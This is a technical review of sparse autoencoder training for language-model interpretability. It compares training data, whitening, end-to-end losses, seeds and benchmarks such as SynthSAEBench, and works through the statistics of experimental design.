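Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how closely an SAE trained on few tokens resembles one trained on many. They trained four SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 160M and Qwen3-8B, using 5, 25, 50 or 500 million tokens. They then matched the latents of each smaller run with those of the 500-million-token run, using Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. The table gives their results for Gemma. The shortfall is how much less of the model's prediction loss an SAE recovers than the 500-million-token SAE does:

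| Tokens | BatchTopK: shortfall | BatchTopK: latents shared | ReLU: shortfall | ReLU: latents shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.007 | 2.2% | 0.005 | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 0.002 | 16.9% | 0.002 | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 0.002 | 28.9% | 0.002 | 47.3% |

An SAE can preserve a model's predictions well without learning reproducible latents. Trained on 50 million tokens, the BatchTopK SAE preserved Gemma's predictions almost perfectly, yet 71% of its latents had no strict match in the larger run. Looser matches can be misleading. One ReLU latent from a 5-million-token run responded to medical topics, particularly cancer, while its closest match in the 500-million-token run responded to mathematical expressions and code.

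These percentages need a baseline, because by the same rule Paulo and Belrose's SAEs shared only 42% of their latents after 8 billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues' runs also seem to have started from the same random weights, which raises agreement. In two of their three example pairs, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries (numbers 2,782 and 1,507), which would be very unlikely by chance.

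The amount of data is also hard to separate from the number of training steps. Ghosh and colleagues say they kept the number of steps fixed, but also that they used each activation only once. At 2,048 activations per step, a single pass through 5 million activations would take about 2,400 steps, and a single pass through 500 million would take about 244,000.

Longer training can make latents worse. On Gemma, ReLU SAEs trained on 500 million tokens scored 0.098 higher on absorption than those trained on 5 million. This is probably because absorption lowers the L1 penalty gradually, so a longer run gives it more time to develop. For BatchTopK, the difference was too noisy to interpret.

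Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the dataset grows, an SAE trained on a random fraction of it converges to the same latents as one trained on all of it, provided that training finds the best dictionary and that only one dictionary is best. More data can't make the best dictionary unique, which may be why the unstable share that Gerasimov and colleagues measure stops falling.

The amount of training data an SAE needs depends on the set-up. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that 51 million tokens were clearly too few for an ordinary L1 SAE on GPT-2 Small. Training on about 205, 410 or 819 million tokens gave nearly the same trade-off between L0 and damage to the model's predictions.

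### Which text the SAE sees

Training adjusts an SAE's latents to reduce the error on its training text, so the choice of text should affect what the latents respond to. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that text unlike the network's own training data produces unreliable latents. They therefore train the SAE on text generated by the network itself. They prompt the network with only the start-of-text token and collect about 100 million tokens of output.

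They compared this text with three collections of instructions and answers, using Pythia models that had no instruction training. For each collection, they trained two TopK SAEs with different seeds and measured the share of latents whose decoder directions matched:

| Training text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model itself | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Written by the other Pythia model | 68.9% | 22.9% |
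| Alpaca instructions | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN | 61.1% | 12.8% |

FLAN did worst on both models, so a poorly suited corpus can reduce agreement. The benefit of self-written text is less certain, because it did no better than Alpaca or Open-Instruct on Pythia 1.4B, and small differences could be noise with only two seeds per setting.

Cho and colleagues compared self-written text with The Pile and FineWeb, two large text collections drawn mostly from the web, on five other models. Self-written text never gave the highest agreement. The largest relative gap was on Llama 3.2 3B, where agreement was 18.4% with self-written text and 22.5% with FineWeb. One likely reason is that the generated texts were not varied enough. Their first tokens covered between 0.4% and 21% of the vocabulary, depending on the model.

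SAEs trained on self-written text did better on other tests. They led in 12 of 18 comparisons of how well a classifier could label texts, and in five of seven models they had fewer latents that fired on more than 10% of random token sequences. Cho and colleagues call such latents fake features, but the test can't show that a latent is an artefact of the corpus, because a latent that fires very often on ordinary text might also fire often on random tokens.

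The choice of activations within a corpus also affects interpretability and reconstruction. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation vector farthest from those already chosen. Farthest-point sampling gave higher automatic interpretation scores in 79% of matched comparisons but worse reconstruction.

Sparsity may explain part of that gain. Farthest-point sampling favours long activation vectors. On Gemma, the vectors it selected at the smallest budget were 29% longer than average. A BatchTopK SAE trained on such vectors probably learns a firing threshold that is too high for ordinary ones. On Qwen3-8B, with k = 80 and 5 million tokens, L0 was 86 after random sampling and 63 after farthest-point sampling.

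### Whitening the activations

The directions along which activations vary most also dominate the latents' scores. Whitening removes this imbalance before the SAE sees the data:

$$\tilde{x} = \Lambda^{-1/2}\, U^{\top} (x - \mu)$$

Here μ is the mean activation vector, the columns of U are the main directions of variation, and Λ contains the variance along each. The formula subtracts the mean, rotates the data onto the main directions, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. The resulting coordinates are uncorrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1.

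Whitening was routine in older work on sparse coding. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, illustrate its benefit with two sparse features mixed in a plane. They tried about a million pairs of dictionary directions. The pair that gave the sparsest code nearly matched the true directions with whitening, but not without it.

This example is much easier than a real network. When there are as many independent features as dimensions, whitening makes their directions perpendicular. Features in superposition outnumber the dimensions, so whitening cannot make all their directions perpendicular.

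Sarawatula and Klindt then trained SAEs on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B with and without whitening. They reversed the whitening before measuring the reconstruction error, so directions with high variance still dominated the error. Whitening therefore changed the latents' scores and, in ReLU SAEs, the sparsity penalty. The average results were:

| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
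|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Bias removal, 20 latents | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Isolation, 20 latents | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening raised the isolation score of the ReLU SAEs by 372%, but the percentage is so large only because the score started near zero. The score was still lower than that of an ordinary TopK SAE.

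Some of the improvement in the ReLU SAEs may come from a change in L0. Whitening changes the size of the activations, so the same λ can produce a different number of active latents. With the weakest of these penalties, Ghosh and colleagues' ReLU SAEs on Gemma had an L0 of about 1,290, so L0 could have fallen a lot. The TopK comparison is cleaner because k is fixed. Only concept detection clearly improved in that comparison, but Chanin found this kind of probing to be the most reliable test.

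Whitening can also change the loss itself. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on a weighted error:

$$(x - \hat{x})^{\top} (\Sigma + \varepsilon I)^{-\alpha} (x - \hat{x}), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and ε is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. With α = 0 this is the ordinary squared error, and with α = 1 it gives all directions roughly equal weight. Raising α reduced the share of unstable latents but substantially lowered explained variance. This suggests that part of the disagreement between seeds lies in low-variance directions, where the ordinary loss differs little between solutions.

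### Matching the network's outputs

A direction can vary a lot without affecting what the network does next, and an ordinary SAE will still use latents to reconstruct it. Braun and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with end-to-end training. They replace the activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the network, and compare its predictions with the original ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

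Here y is the network's original prediction, ŷ is its prediction from the reconstruction, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree. The network's weights stay frozen. This loss doesn't require the reconstruction to resemble the original activations, so the network could reach the same prediction in a different way. A second version therefore adds a penalty for squared error at all later layers.

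Braun and colleagues trained SAEs with 46,080 latents on layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. These three did roughly equal damage to the model's predictions:

| Training | L0 | Live latents | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed about twice as many active latents as the SAEs trained with end-to-end losses, so the number of latents needed per input depends on what the SAE is trained to preserve. Training with the end-to-end losses took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

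The loss also changed what latents responded to. In one group of similar latents, the ordinary SAE had separate latents for phrases such as "goes by", "led by" and "Directed by", while the SAE trained with later layers had latents that responded to "by" or "from" in many different contexts. In layer 10, the ordinary SAE had 593 latents, and the SAE trained with later layers had two, in a cluster associated with a single direction, which mainly marks the first position in a text.

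Pure end-to-end SAEs, which are trained only to match the model's outputs, learned quite different latents from different seeds. Ordinary SAEs and those also trained to match later layers were much more consistent across seeds. The pure end-to-end SAEs also shrank their reconstructions to about 31% of the original length in layer 6, because GPT-2 rescales these vectors before using them. Automatic interpretation scores did not differ between ordinary SAEs and those also trained to match later layers at similar L0.

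The saving in L0 might be smaller with newer SAE designs. Braun and colleagues compared their losses only on SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty, a design that later came last on fidelity in Karvonen and colleagues' comparison. Part of the saving could come from avoiding weaknesses that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs also avoid.

### Penalising the weights

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds an L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights, to a TopK SAE:

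$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_w \big( \lVert W_{\text{enc}} \rVert_2^2 + \lVert W_{\text{dec}} \rVert_2^2 \big)$$

The decoder directions have a fixed length of 1, so in practice the penalty acts only on the encoder. It shrinks every latent's encoder weights at each step, whether or not the latent fires. The reconstruction loss increases the weights of useful latents again, but it has little effect on a latent that rarely fires, so that latent's weights can shrink until it never reaches the top k.

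The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 70M, using three seeds. The penalty raised the share of live latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict rule from under 2% to about 35%. At k = 40, however, only 1,699 latents were still live, about 10% of the dictionary.

The latents that survived the penalty also seemed better for steering. The researchers sampled 300 live latents from each SAE, used a language model to describe them, and steered each described latent on three prompts. A second language model judged whether the output had moved towards the described concept. Steering succeeded in 6.3% of attempts without the penalty (57 of 900) and 13.0% with it (72 of 555).

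The denominators differ because the researchers excluded 115 of the penalised SAE's 300 latents for lacking a valid description. Counting those latents as failures gives 72 successes in 900 attempts, or 8.0%, which is too close to 6.3% to rule out chance. The doubling therefore applies only to latents that a language model could describe.

The improvement in agreement is larger, but it could come from the penalty itself or from the smaller dictionary. The number of latents shared between seeds rose from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 590 (35% of 1,699). Deleting latents that differed between seeds could not have increased that number, so the surviving latents must have changed as well.

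They might have changed in the same way in a dictionary that was small from the start. Paulo and Belrose's finding that narrower SAEs agree more across seeds supports this explanation. So does the average similarity between decoder directions at k = 40, which was 0.043 without the penalty and 0.042 among the surviving features. At k = 320 the similarity fell from 0.035 to 0.028, below the 0.035 expected of random directions, so the penalty may do more than prune when k is high. Even at k = 320, however, the surviving features are being compared with a dictionary many times larger.

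Settling the question would take an SAE with about 1,700 latents and no penalty. The researchers leave this experiment to future work, but they suspect that dictionary size explains most of the benefit. The unpenalised SAEs were also an unusually weak baseline. Fewer than 10% of their decoder directions had a match in another run, compared with about 75% in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs of the same width.

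### Learning rate and batch size

Braun and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, in three layers of GPT-2 Small and kept everything else fixed. Rates above their default of 0.0005 left fewer live latents for the same damage to the model's predictions. Up to a point, raising the rate also improved the trade-off between L0 and damage in very sparse SAEs, but not in denser ones. Higher rates also made training less stable, as L0 fell early and then rose slowly. The researchers did not test whether the remaining latents were more specialised.

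The learning rate may also affect how many latents SAEs trained from different seeds share. In Cho and colleagues' experiments on text the models wrote themselves, SAEs trained at a rate of 0.0002 shared between 53% and 71% of their latents. At 0.0001 they shared 18% to 29%, and at 0.00006 only 9%. With short training and small updates, latents may not move far enough from their random starts to converge. The evidence is only suggestive, because the lower rates were used with larger models, and SAEs for Gemma 2 2B shared only 39% at a higher rate of 0.0003.

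These studies include no comparable sweep of batch size. Ghosh and colleagues used 2,048 activations per step throughout, as did Sarawatula and Klindt, while Gerasimov and colleagues used 8,192. Their SAEs also differ in design, data and learning rate, so comparing them can't show how batch size affects sparsity or specialisation.

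## Which experiments can separate the causes?

An experiment can show that one design choice changes what latents respond to only if it keeps the other causes constant. This is difficult with SAEs because changing one setting often changes several others.

### Causes that change together

Changing the architecture often changes L0, because designs with a sparsity penalty don't set it directly. If a JumpReLU SAE has an L0 of 90 and a TopK SAE has an L0 of 64, any other difference between them could come from the activation function or from the 26 extra active latents per input.

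Dead latents reduce an SAE's effective width, which can confound comparisons between designs. On artificial data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs did worse at low L0s, but many of the latents had almost stopped firing. An auxiliary loss computed separately for each nested dictionary revived some of them and improved the SAEs, so dead latents probably explain part of the poor performance. Adjusting the results statistically for the number of live latents would not solve the problem, because the design affects that number. A better test would repeat the comparison with a training recipe that keeps latents alive in both designs.

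A random seed can also control several things at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the starting weights, randomness in the optimiser and the order of the data as separate sources of disagreement between SAEs. *SALVE* (2025) trained ten autoencoders with different starting weights and data shuffling. They learned different latents, yet suppressing a class had nearly the same effect in all ten. Varying both the weights and the shuffling makes that agreement more convincing, but it can't show which of the two made the latents differ.

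Artificial data can have confounds too. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, varied how many features came in parent–child pairs, where the child never occurs without its parent. Pairing a feature with a parent also made it rarer, so that it appeared on one input in 1,024 instead of one in 32. Plascencia points out that this mixes any effect of hierarchy with an effect of rarity.

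Finally, a difference in scores can come from noise rather than from the factor being tested. Two SAEs that differ only in their seeds get different scores, and a single SAE can get different scores on repeated runs of a test that selects its examples at random.

### Gemma Scope's single seed

The Gemma Scope SAEs show how a shared seed can complicate a result. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) asked whether SAEs trained on different layers of Gemma 2 learn similar latents. They rescaled each latent by its firing threshold, then paired the two SAEs' latents one-to-one to minimise the squared difference between their weights. A language model then compared the descriptions of the paired latents. Almost no pairs had the same meaning in the early layers, but the number rose after the tenth layer.

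Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, and argued that the matches probably depend on that shared seed. If latent 500 starts in the same direction in the SAEs for two layers and hardly moves in either, the two copies will match regardless of what the layers represent.

Two of Balagansky and colleagues' results suggest that the shared seed doesn't fully explain the matches. Pairing latents by their position in the dictionary gave a high error, so most latents can't have stayed near a shared starting direction. Matching also failed in the early layers, although those SAEs had the same seed. (The researchers suspect that large differences in L0 between the early layers were responsible.) Features may also persist from layer to layer, since each layer adds to the residual stream without replacing it. But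 a minority of latents could still match because of the seed, and an average error would not reveal them.

Training SAEs with two seeds on each of two neighbouring layers would show whether sharing a seed makes latents match better across layers. If the matches come only from features that persist across layers, latents should match equally well whether or not the SAEs share a seed. If latents match better when the SAEs share a seed, the difference would measure the seed's contribution.

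### What each design isolates

| Design | What it isolates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same L0 for every architecture | Differences that don't come from the number of active latents | Whether each architecture is near its own best L0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | The effect of the starting weights | The effect of data order |
| Same starting weights, different data order | The effect of data order | The effect of the starting weights |
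| Start at the true features | Whether the loss keeps an SAE at the right answer | Whether training can get there from a random start |
| Synthetic data with known features | Which latents are wrong, and how | Whether real networks resemble the data |

Matching L0 is hard for designs with a sparsity penalty, which sometimes missed their targets in Karvonen and colleagues' comparison. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wrote a controller that adjusts the penalty strength λ during training. It raises λ when a running average of L0 is above the target and lowers λ when the average is below. Each step changes λ by at most 0.03%, and the changes become 100 times smaller while L0 is moving towards the target, which prevents overshooting.

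To separate the effects of starting weights and data order, researchers need a separate random seed for each. Paulo and Belrose varied only the starting weights, so their estimates leave out any disagreement that different data orders would add.

Plascencia removed the effect of data order by using all 262,144 training examples in every update. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, and the SAEs used ReLU and an L1 penalty. None of the 200 SAEs, trained at ten settings from 20 random starts each, recovered all the features. Plascencia then repeated one setting from the same 20 starts with random batches of 4,096 examples. The median similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.727 with full batches and 0.739 with random ones, so random batches did not cause the failure. Doubling the length of full-batch training raised the median only to 0.729.

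The failure may still be due more to L0 than to the architecture. At that setting, about 115 latents were active on an average input (counting even extremely weak activations), but only about six features were present. Across the ten settings, the share of active latents was between 9.9 and 27.9 times the share of features present. Researchers could use a controller like Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's to test whether the same design recovers the features at the right L0.

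Researchers can also separate stages of training. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), one stage trains a dictionary and another trains a selector, which chooses latents for predicting a patient's outcome. Retraining both with each new seed mixes the variation from the two stages, so the researchers also retrained the dictionary alone and then the selector alone with a fixed dictionary, using five seeds each.

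Initialising an SAE at the true features can show whether the loss or the optimisation keeps SAEs from learning them. If training moves the SAE away from those features, as it did in the low-L0 toy models, the loss is the cause. If the SAE stays there but randomly initialised SAEs end up elsewhere, the cause is that training can't find the solution from a random start.

### A crossed design

Changing one factor at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of factors. A crossed design trains SAEs at every combination. The following one is an illustration, not a published experiment:

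- three architectures: TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU
- three L0 values: 50, 100 and 200
- two initialisations: random directions, and directions taken partly from the data
- five seeds for each combination

This makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 90 SAEs, each of which can be used in several comparisons. A main effect is the average effect of one factor over all settings of the others, so the main effect of architecture is estimated by comparing three groups of 30 SAEs, and that of initialisation by comparing two groups of 45.

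Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose that BatchTopK scores 0.03 higher than JumpReLU at an L0 of 50, the same at 100, and 0.03 lower at 200. The main effect, averaged over the three L0 values, is zero, but a study that tested only an L0 of 50 would conclude that BatchTopK is better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found evidence that JumpReLU has a higher best L0 than BatchTopK, which makes such an interaction plausible.

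The five SAEs at each combination differ only in their seeds, so their spread measures seed variance. Pooling the spread over all 18 combinations would estimate the standard deviation to within about 20% if the standard deviation is similar across combinations. It may not be, because some designs are more stable than others.

If the seed sets both the starting weights and the data order, this design still can't separate their effects. Crossing three sets of starting weights with two data orders would separate them, but would require six SAEs per combination, or 108 in total. Five SAEs form ten pairs for measuring shared latents, but each SAE appears in four of them, so the pairs are not ten independent measurements.

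### How many runs a comparison needs

If the scores in both groups have a standard deviation of s between seeds, and each group has n SAEs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$\text{SE} = s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Korznikov and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with three seeds and tested how well a single latent could detect a labelled concept. The average accuracy was 0.721, with a standard deviation of 0.026. With that spread, the difference between the means of two groups of three SAEs has a standard error of 0.026 × √(2/3), or about 0.021. Their JumpReLU SAEs averaged 0.704. The difference of 0.017 is smaller than its standard error, so it provides almost no evidence about which design is better.

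Reducing the standard error to 0.005 takes

$$n = \frac{2s^2}{\text{SE}^2} = \frac{2 \times 0.026^2}{0.005^2} \approx 54$$

Even with 54 SAEs in each group, a difference would have to be about 0.01, or two standard errors, to stand out clearly from noise. Chanin's SAEs for the same model took about three hours each on one high-end GPU, so training both groups would take over 300 GPU-hours.

The figure of 54 is very uncertain because it depends on a standard deviation estimated from only three runs. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for that standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to six times it. The required number of SAEs grows with the square of the standard deviation, so it could be as low as 15 or far above 54.

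The crossed design uses its SAEs more efficiently. With the same standard deviation of 0.026, the standard errors would be:

| Comparison | SAEs in each group | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One initialisation against the other | 45 | 0.005 |
| One architecture against another, or one L0 against another | 30 | 0.007 |
| Whether the gap between two architectures changes between two L0 values | 10 (four groups) | 0.016 |
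| One exact combination against another | 5 | 0.016 |

Main effects are therefore much easier to detect than interactions, even though interactions are a main reason for choosing a crossed design.

Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. If both architectures use the same starting weights and data order, some seeds may raise or lower both scores together, and subtracting one score from the other cancels this shared effect. With a correlation of 0.5 between paired scores, 27 SAEs per group would estimate the difference as precisely as 54 unpaired SAEs per group.

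The choice of score matters even more. For the same three BatchTopK SAEs, the standard deviation of explained variance was 0.001, so three SAEs per group would give a standard error below 0.001. But explained variance is a poor measure of specialisation.

### SynthSAEBench

Synthetic data remove much of this noise, and their true features are known. In February 2026, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released SynthSAEBench, the dataset that earlier sections drew on. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They estimate that its feature directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

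The dataset generates each activation vector in four steps:

1. It draws a random number from a normal distribution for each feature, with weak correlations between features. A feature is present if its number exceeds a threshold set by its frequency. The thresholds run from 0.25 standard deviations, for a feature with a frequency of 40%, to 3.29, for one with a frequency of 0.05%.
2. It applies a hierarchy. Two thirds of the features (10,880) belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can occur only with its parent. If several children of the same parent are present, only one of them survives, chosen at random.
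3. It gives each remaining feature a strength, which averages about 5 for the most common features and 4 for the rarest. A child is stronger when its parent is stronger.
4. It multiplies each feature's direction by its strength, adds the results together, and adds a fixed offset.

The hierarchy would normally make child features rarer, which is the confound in Plascencia's data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid this by raising a child's chance in the first step so that its final frequency stays about the same. They can then change the depth of the hierarchy without greatly changing how often features occur.

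The researchers trained each of five designs with five seeds at each L0, and for most designs the spread between seeds was too small to see in their plots. BatchTopK and JumpReLU had nearly identical F1 scores at L0s of 20 and 25. When the researchers varied the correlations, feature frequencies and hierarchy, Matryoshka still matched the true features best and Matching Pursuit still had the best explained variance, with some exceptions. For example, when feature strengths varied widely, the old L1 design matched the true directions best, and the researchers don't know why.

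Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied how much the features overlapped by changing the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536, while keeping the number of features and the L0 of the SAEs fixed. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more, and explained variance fell for every design except Matching Pursuit. At each step, Matching Pursuit picks the latent that best matches whatever the previous picks left unexplained, and subtracts that latent's contribution. Its reconstruction improved as the overlap increased, which suggests that it fits noise.

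An SAE that repeatedly picks the latent that best matches the remaining error can improve its reconstruction with latents whose features are absent. As a rough calculation, suppose the unexplained part of an input is unrelated to every latent. Among 4,096 random directions in 256 dimensions, the best match still has a cosine similarity of about 0.22, so subtracting it removes about 5% of the squared error. Ten such picks remove about 40%, compared with only about 8% in 1,536 dimensions.

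Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a minimum test, since a design that fails when every feature is a straight direction is unlikely to work on a language model. That is reasonable for designs that assume straight directions, but less fair to a design like SpaDE, which also allows for concepts that differ in strength or form separate clusters. Passing the test doesn't show that a design will work on a real network.

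### Why two synthetic tests disagree

Korznikov and colleagues got much worse results on their own artificial data, which had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct L0 of 20, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none.

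When feature frequencies varied widely, each of the four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them common features.

Part of the disagreement with SynthSAEBench comes from the data:

| | Korznikov and colleagues | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 3,200 in 100 | 16,384 in 768 |
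| Latents | 3,200 | 4,096 |
| Average number of features present | 20 | 34 |
| Similarity of a feature to its nearest neighbour | about 0.36 | about 0.15 |
| Interference, relative to a feature's strength | about 0.45 | about 0.21 |
| Feature frequencies | all 0.6%, or from 0.0003% to 6% | 0.05% to 40% |
| Correlations and hierarchy | No | Yes |

Interference here means the typical score that a correct latent gets from other features when its own is absent. With random directions and equal strengths, it is about √(L0/D) times a feature's strength. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, each input has only 20 present features, but about 40 absent ones would score higher than the typical present one. In SynthSAEBench, an absent feature should almost never score that high. An encoder that thresholds dot products therefore has a much harder task in Korznikov and colleagues' data, even with a perfect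 dictionary.

The two tests also differ in which features count towards the score. When feature frequencies vary, half of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' test each occur on fewer than one input in 2,200, so they are rarer than the rarest feature in SynthSAEBench. The SAEs in SynthSAEBench have only enough latents for a quarter of the features, and missing the rest doesn't lower their scores.

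None of this explains why TopK succeeded on the data where BatchTopK failed. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. The limit doesn't fit the data especially well, because when features are equally frequent, the number present in an input has a standard deviation of about 4.5, and fewer than one input in ten contains exactly 20. BatchTopK lets the number of active features vary between inputs, which should suit these data better. Its failure therefore suggests that the difference arises during training.

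A rerun on SynthSAEBench supports this explanation. Korznikov and colleagues trained the same four designs on it, with these results (match is the average similarity between true features and their closest latents):

| Design | Explained variance, k = 20 | Match, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Match, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
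| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK still did best, so its advantage doesn't depend on the simple dataset. Korznikov and colleagues call the advantage an artefact of that dataset because partly frozen TopK SAEs came close to fully trained ones on Gemma. That experiment could not test whether TopK recovers more of Gemma's true features, because nobody knows what they are.

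The Matryoshka result is harder to reconcile with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, whose Matryoshka SAEs matched the features best on the same dataset. When Chanin trained 35 SAEs on that dataset, using five designs including BatchTopK and Matryoshka, the average match was between 0.56 and 0.79. The studies calculate the match differently, but that probably doesn't explain the low scores, because TopK scored well on Korznikov and colleagues' measure. Differences in training are a more likely cause. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned JumpReLU for these data and improved Matryoshka's auxiliary loss, while Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their first test.

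BatchTopK's near-total failure therefore looks more like a problem with training than a fixed property of the architecture. Researchers could check this by starting a BatchTopK SAE at the true features to see whether it stays there, and by training TopK and BatchTopK with each group's recipe. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, so it is unclear whether it would also beat a well-tuned Matryoshka SAE.

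### Which scores can detect a difference

Real networks have no ground truth, so researchers rely on indirect tests such as those in SAEBench. In May 2026, Chanin audited six of them for noise and agreement with ground truth.

Scores varied much less when the same SAE was scored repeatedly than when it was retrained. Five scorings of a Gemma Scope SAE had a standard deviation of 0.009 on the standard test of detecting a concept from one latent. Korznikov and colleagues measured 0.026 across retrained SAEs on what appears to be the same test. Repeated scoring alone therefore understates the uncertainty when comparing two designs.

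To measure retraining noise directly, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and scored each SAE at nine points during training. The variants differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. The variance in the scores had three sources:

| Test | Variant | Seed | Point in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
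| Concept detection, 113 datasets, one latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL (editing one fact without changing others) | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automatic interpretation | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| Isolation, ten latents | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| Bias removal, ten latents | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Concept detection, standard datasets, one latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

In simulations of pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in 1,000 trials. Only seven of the 34 scores in the audit exceeded 20%, and four of those were basic measures such as squared error and the share of live latents. The last column includes real improvement during training, so it overstates the noise for scores that rise steadily. Even so, the standard concept-detection test depended far more on the seed than on the variant. If it were used to compare four similar variants with one seed each, chance would largely determine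 which scored highest.

A score can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin therefore built artificial versions of three tests for the 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, and calculated the rank correlation between each test's scores and two measures of true quality:

| Test | Latents used | Correlation with match to true directions | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting one feature | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
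| Detecting one feature | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Detecting a combination of features | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Isolation | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| Isolation | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| Bias removal | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Bias removal | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Concept detection tracked the match to true directions fairly well. It tracked F1 less closely, probably because the classifier can set its own threshold for each latent and so ignore false positives. With 16 latents, it could barely distinguish between SAEs, because nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though how well they matched the true directions varied widely.

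Isolation and bias removal failed the audit. At the usual setting of ten latents, isolation was unrelated to the match with true directions and negatively related to F1. On bias removal, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true directions and activations, although the metric otherwise looks acceptable at ten latents. This is probably because a perfect SAE needs only one latent for the feature that the test tries to remove, so deleting ten also destroys unrelated information. The problem would be worse with 500 latents, where the correlation turns negative.

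The tests also differ in which half of the SAE they examine. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent fired on the same inputs but wrote in the wrong direction. The scores for both concept-detection tests and for automatic interpretation hardly changed, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Concept detection and automatic interpretation therefore can't reveal a fault confined to the decoder.

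## What does sparsity show about interpretability?

A low L0 is not evidence that an SAE has found sparse features in the data. A TopK SAE with k = 64 activates at most 64 latents on any input, including random noise, because the designer fixed that number before training. A sparsity penalty gives the designer less direct control, but it can still push L0 down on almost any data. L0 is informative only when considered alongside the reconstruction error and compared with results on similar data that contain no sparse features.

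### What a random dictionary can reconstruct

An SAE can reconstruct a surprising amount from directions that mean nothing. Take an untrained dictionary of M random directions in D dimensions, and keep the k latents with the highest scores for each input. If the activations have a suitable scale, a rough calculation gives the share of the variance that these latents explain:

$$\text{share explained} \approx \frac{S}{1+S}, \qquad S = \frac{k}{D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[v^2 \mid v > t\big], \qquad t = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{M}\right)$$

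Here v is a latent's score divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and t is the cut-off for the top k. S is the share that the chosen latents would explain if their directions were perpendicular. The directions overlap slightly because they all point partly towards the same input, and dividing by 1 + S corrects for this.

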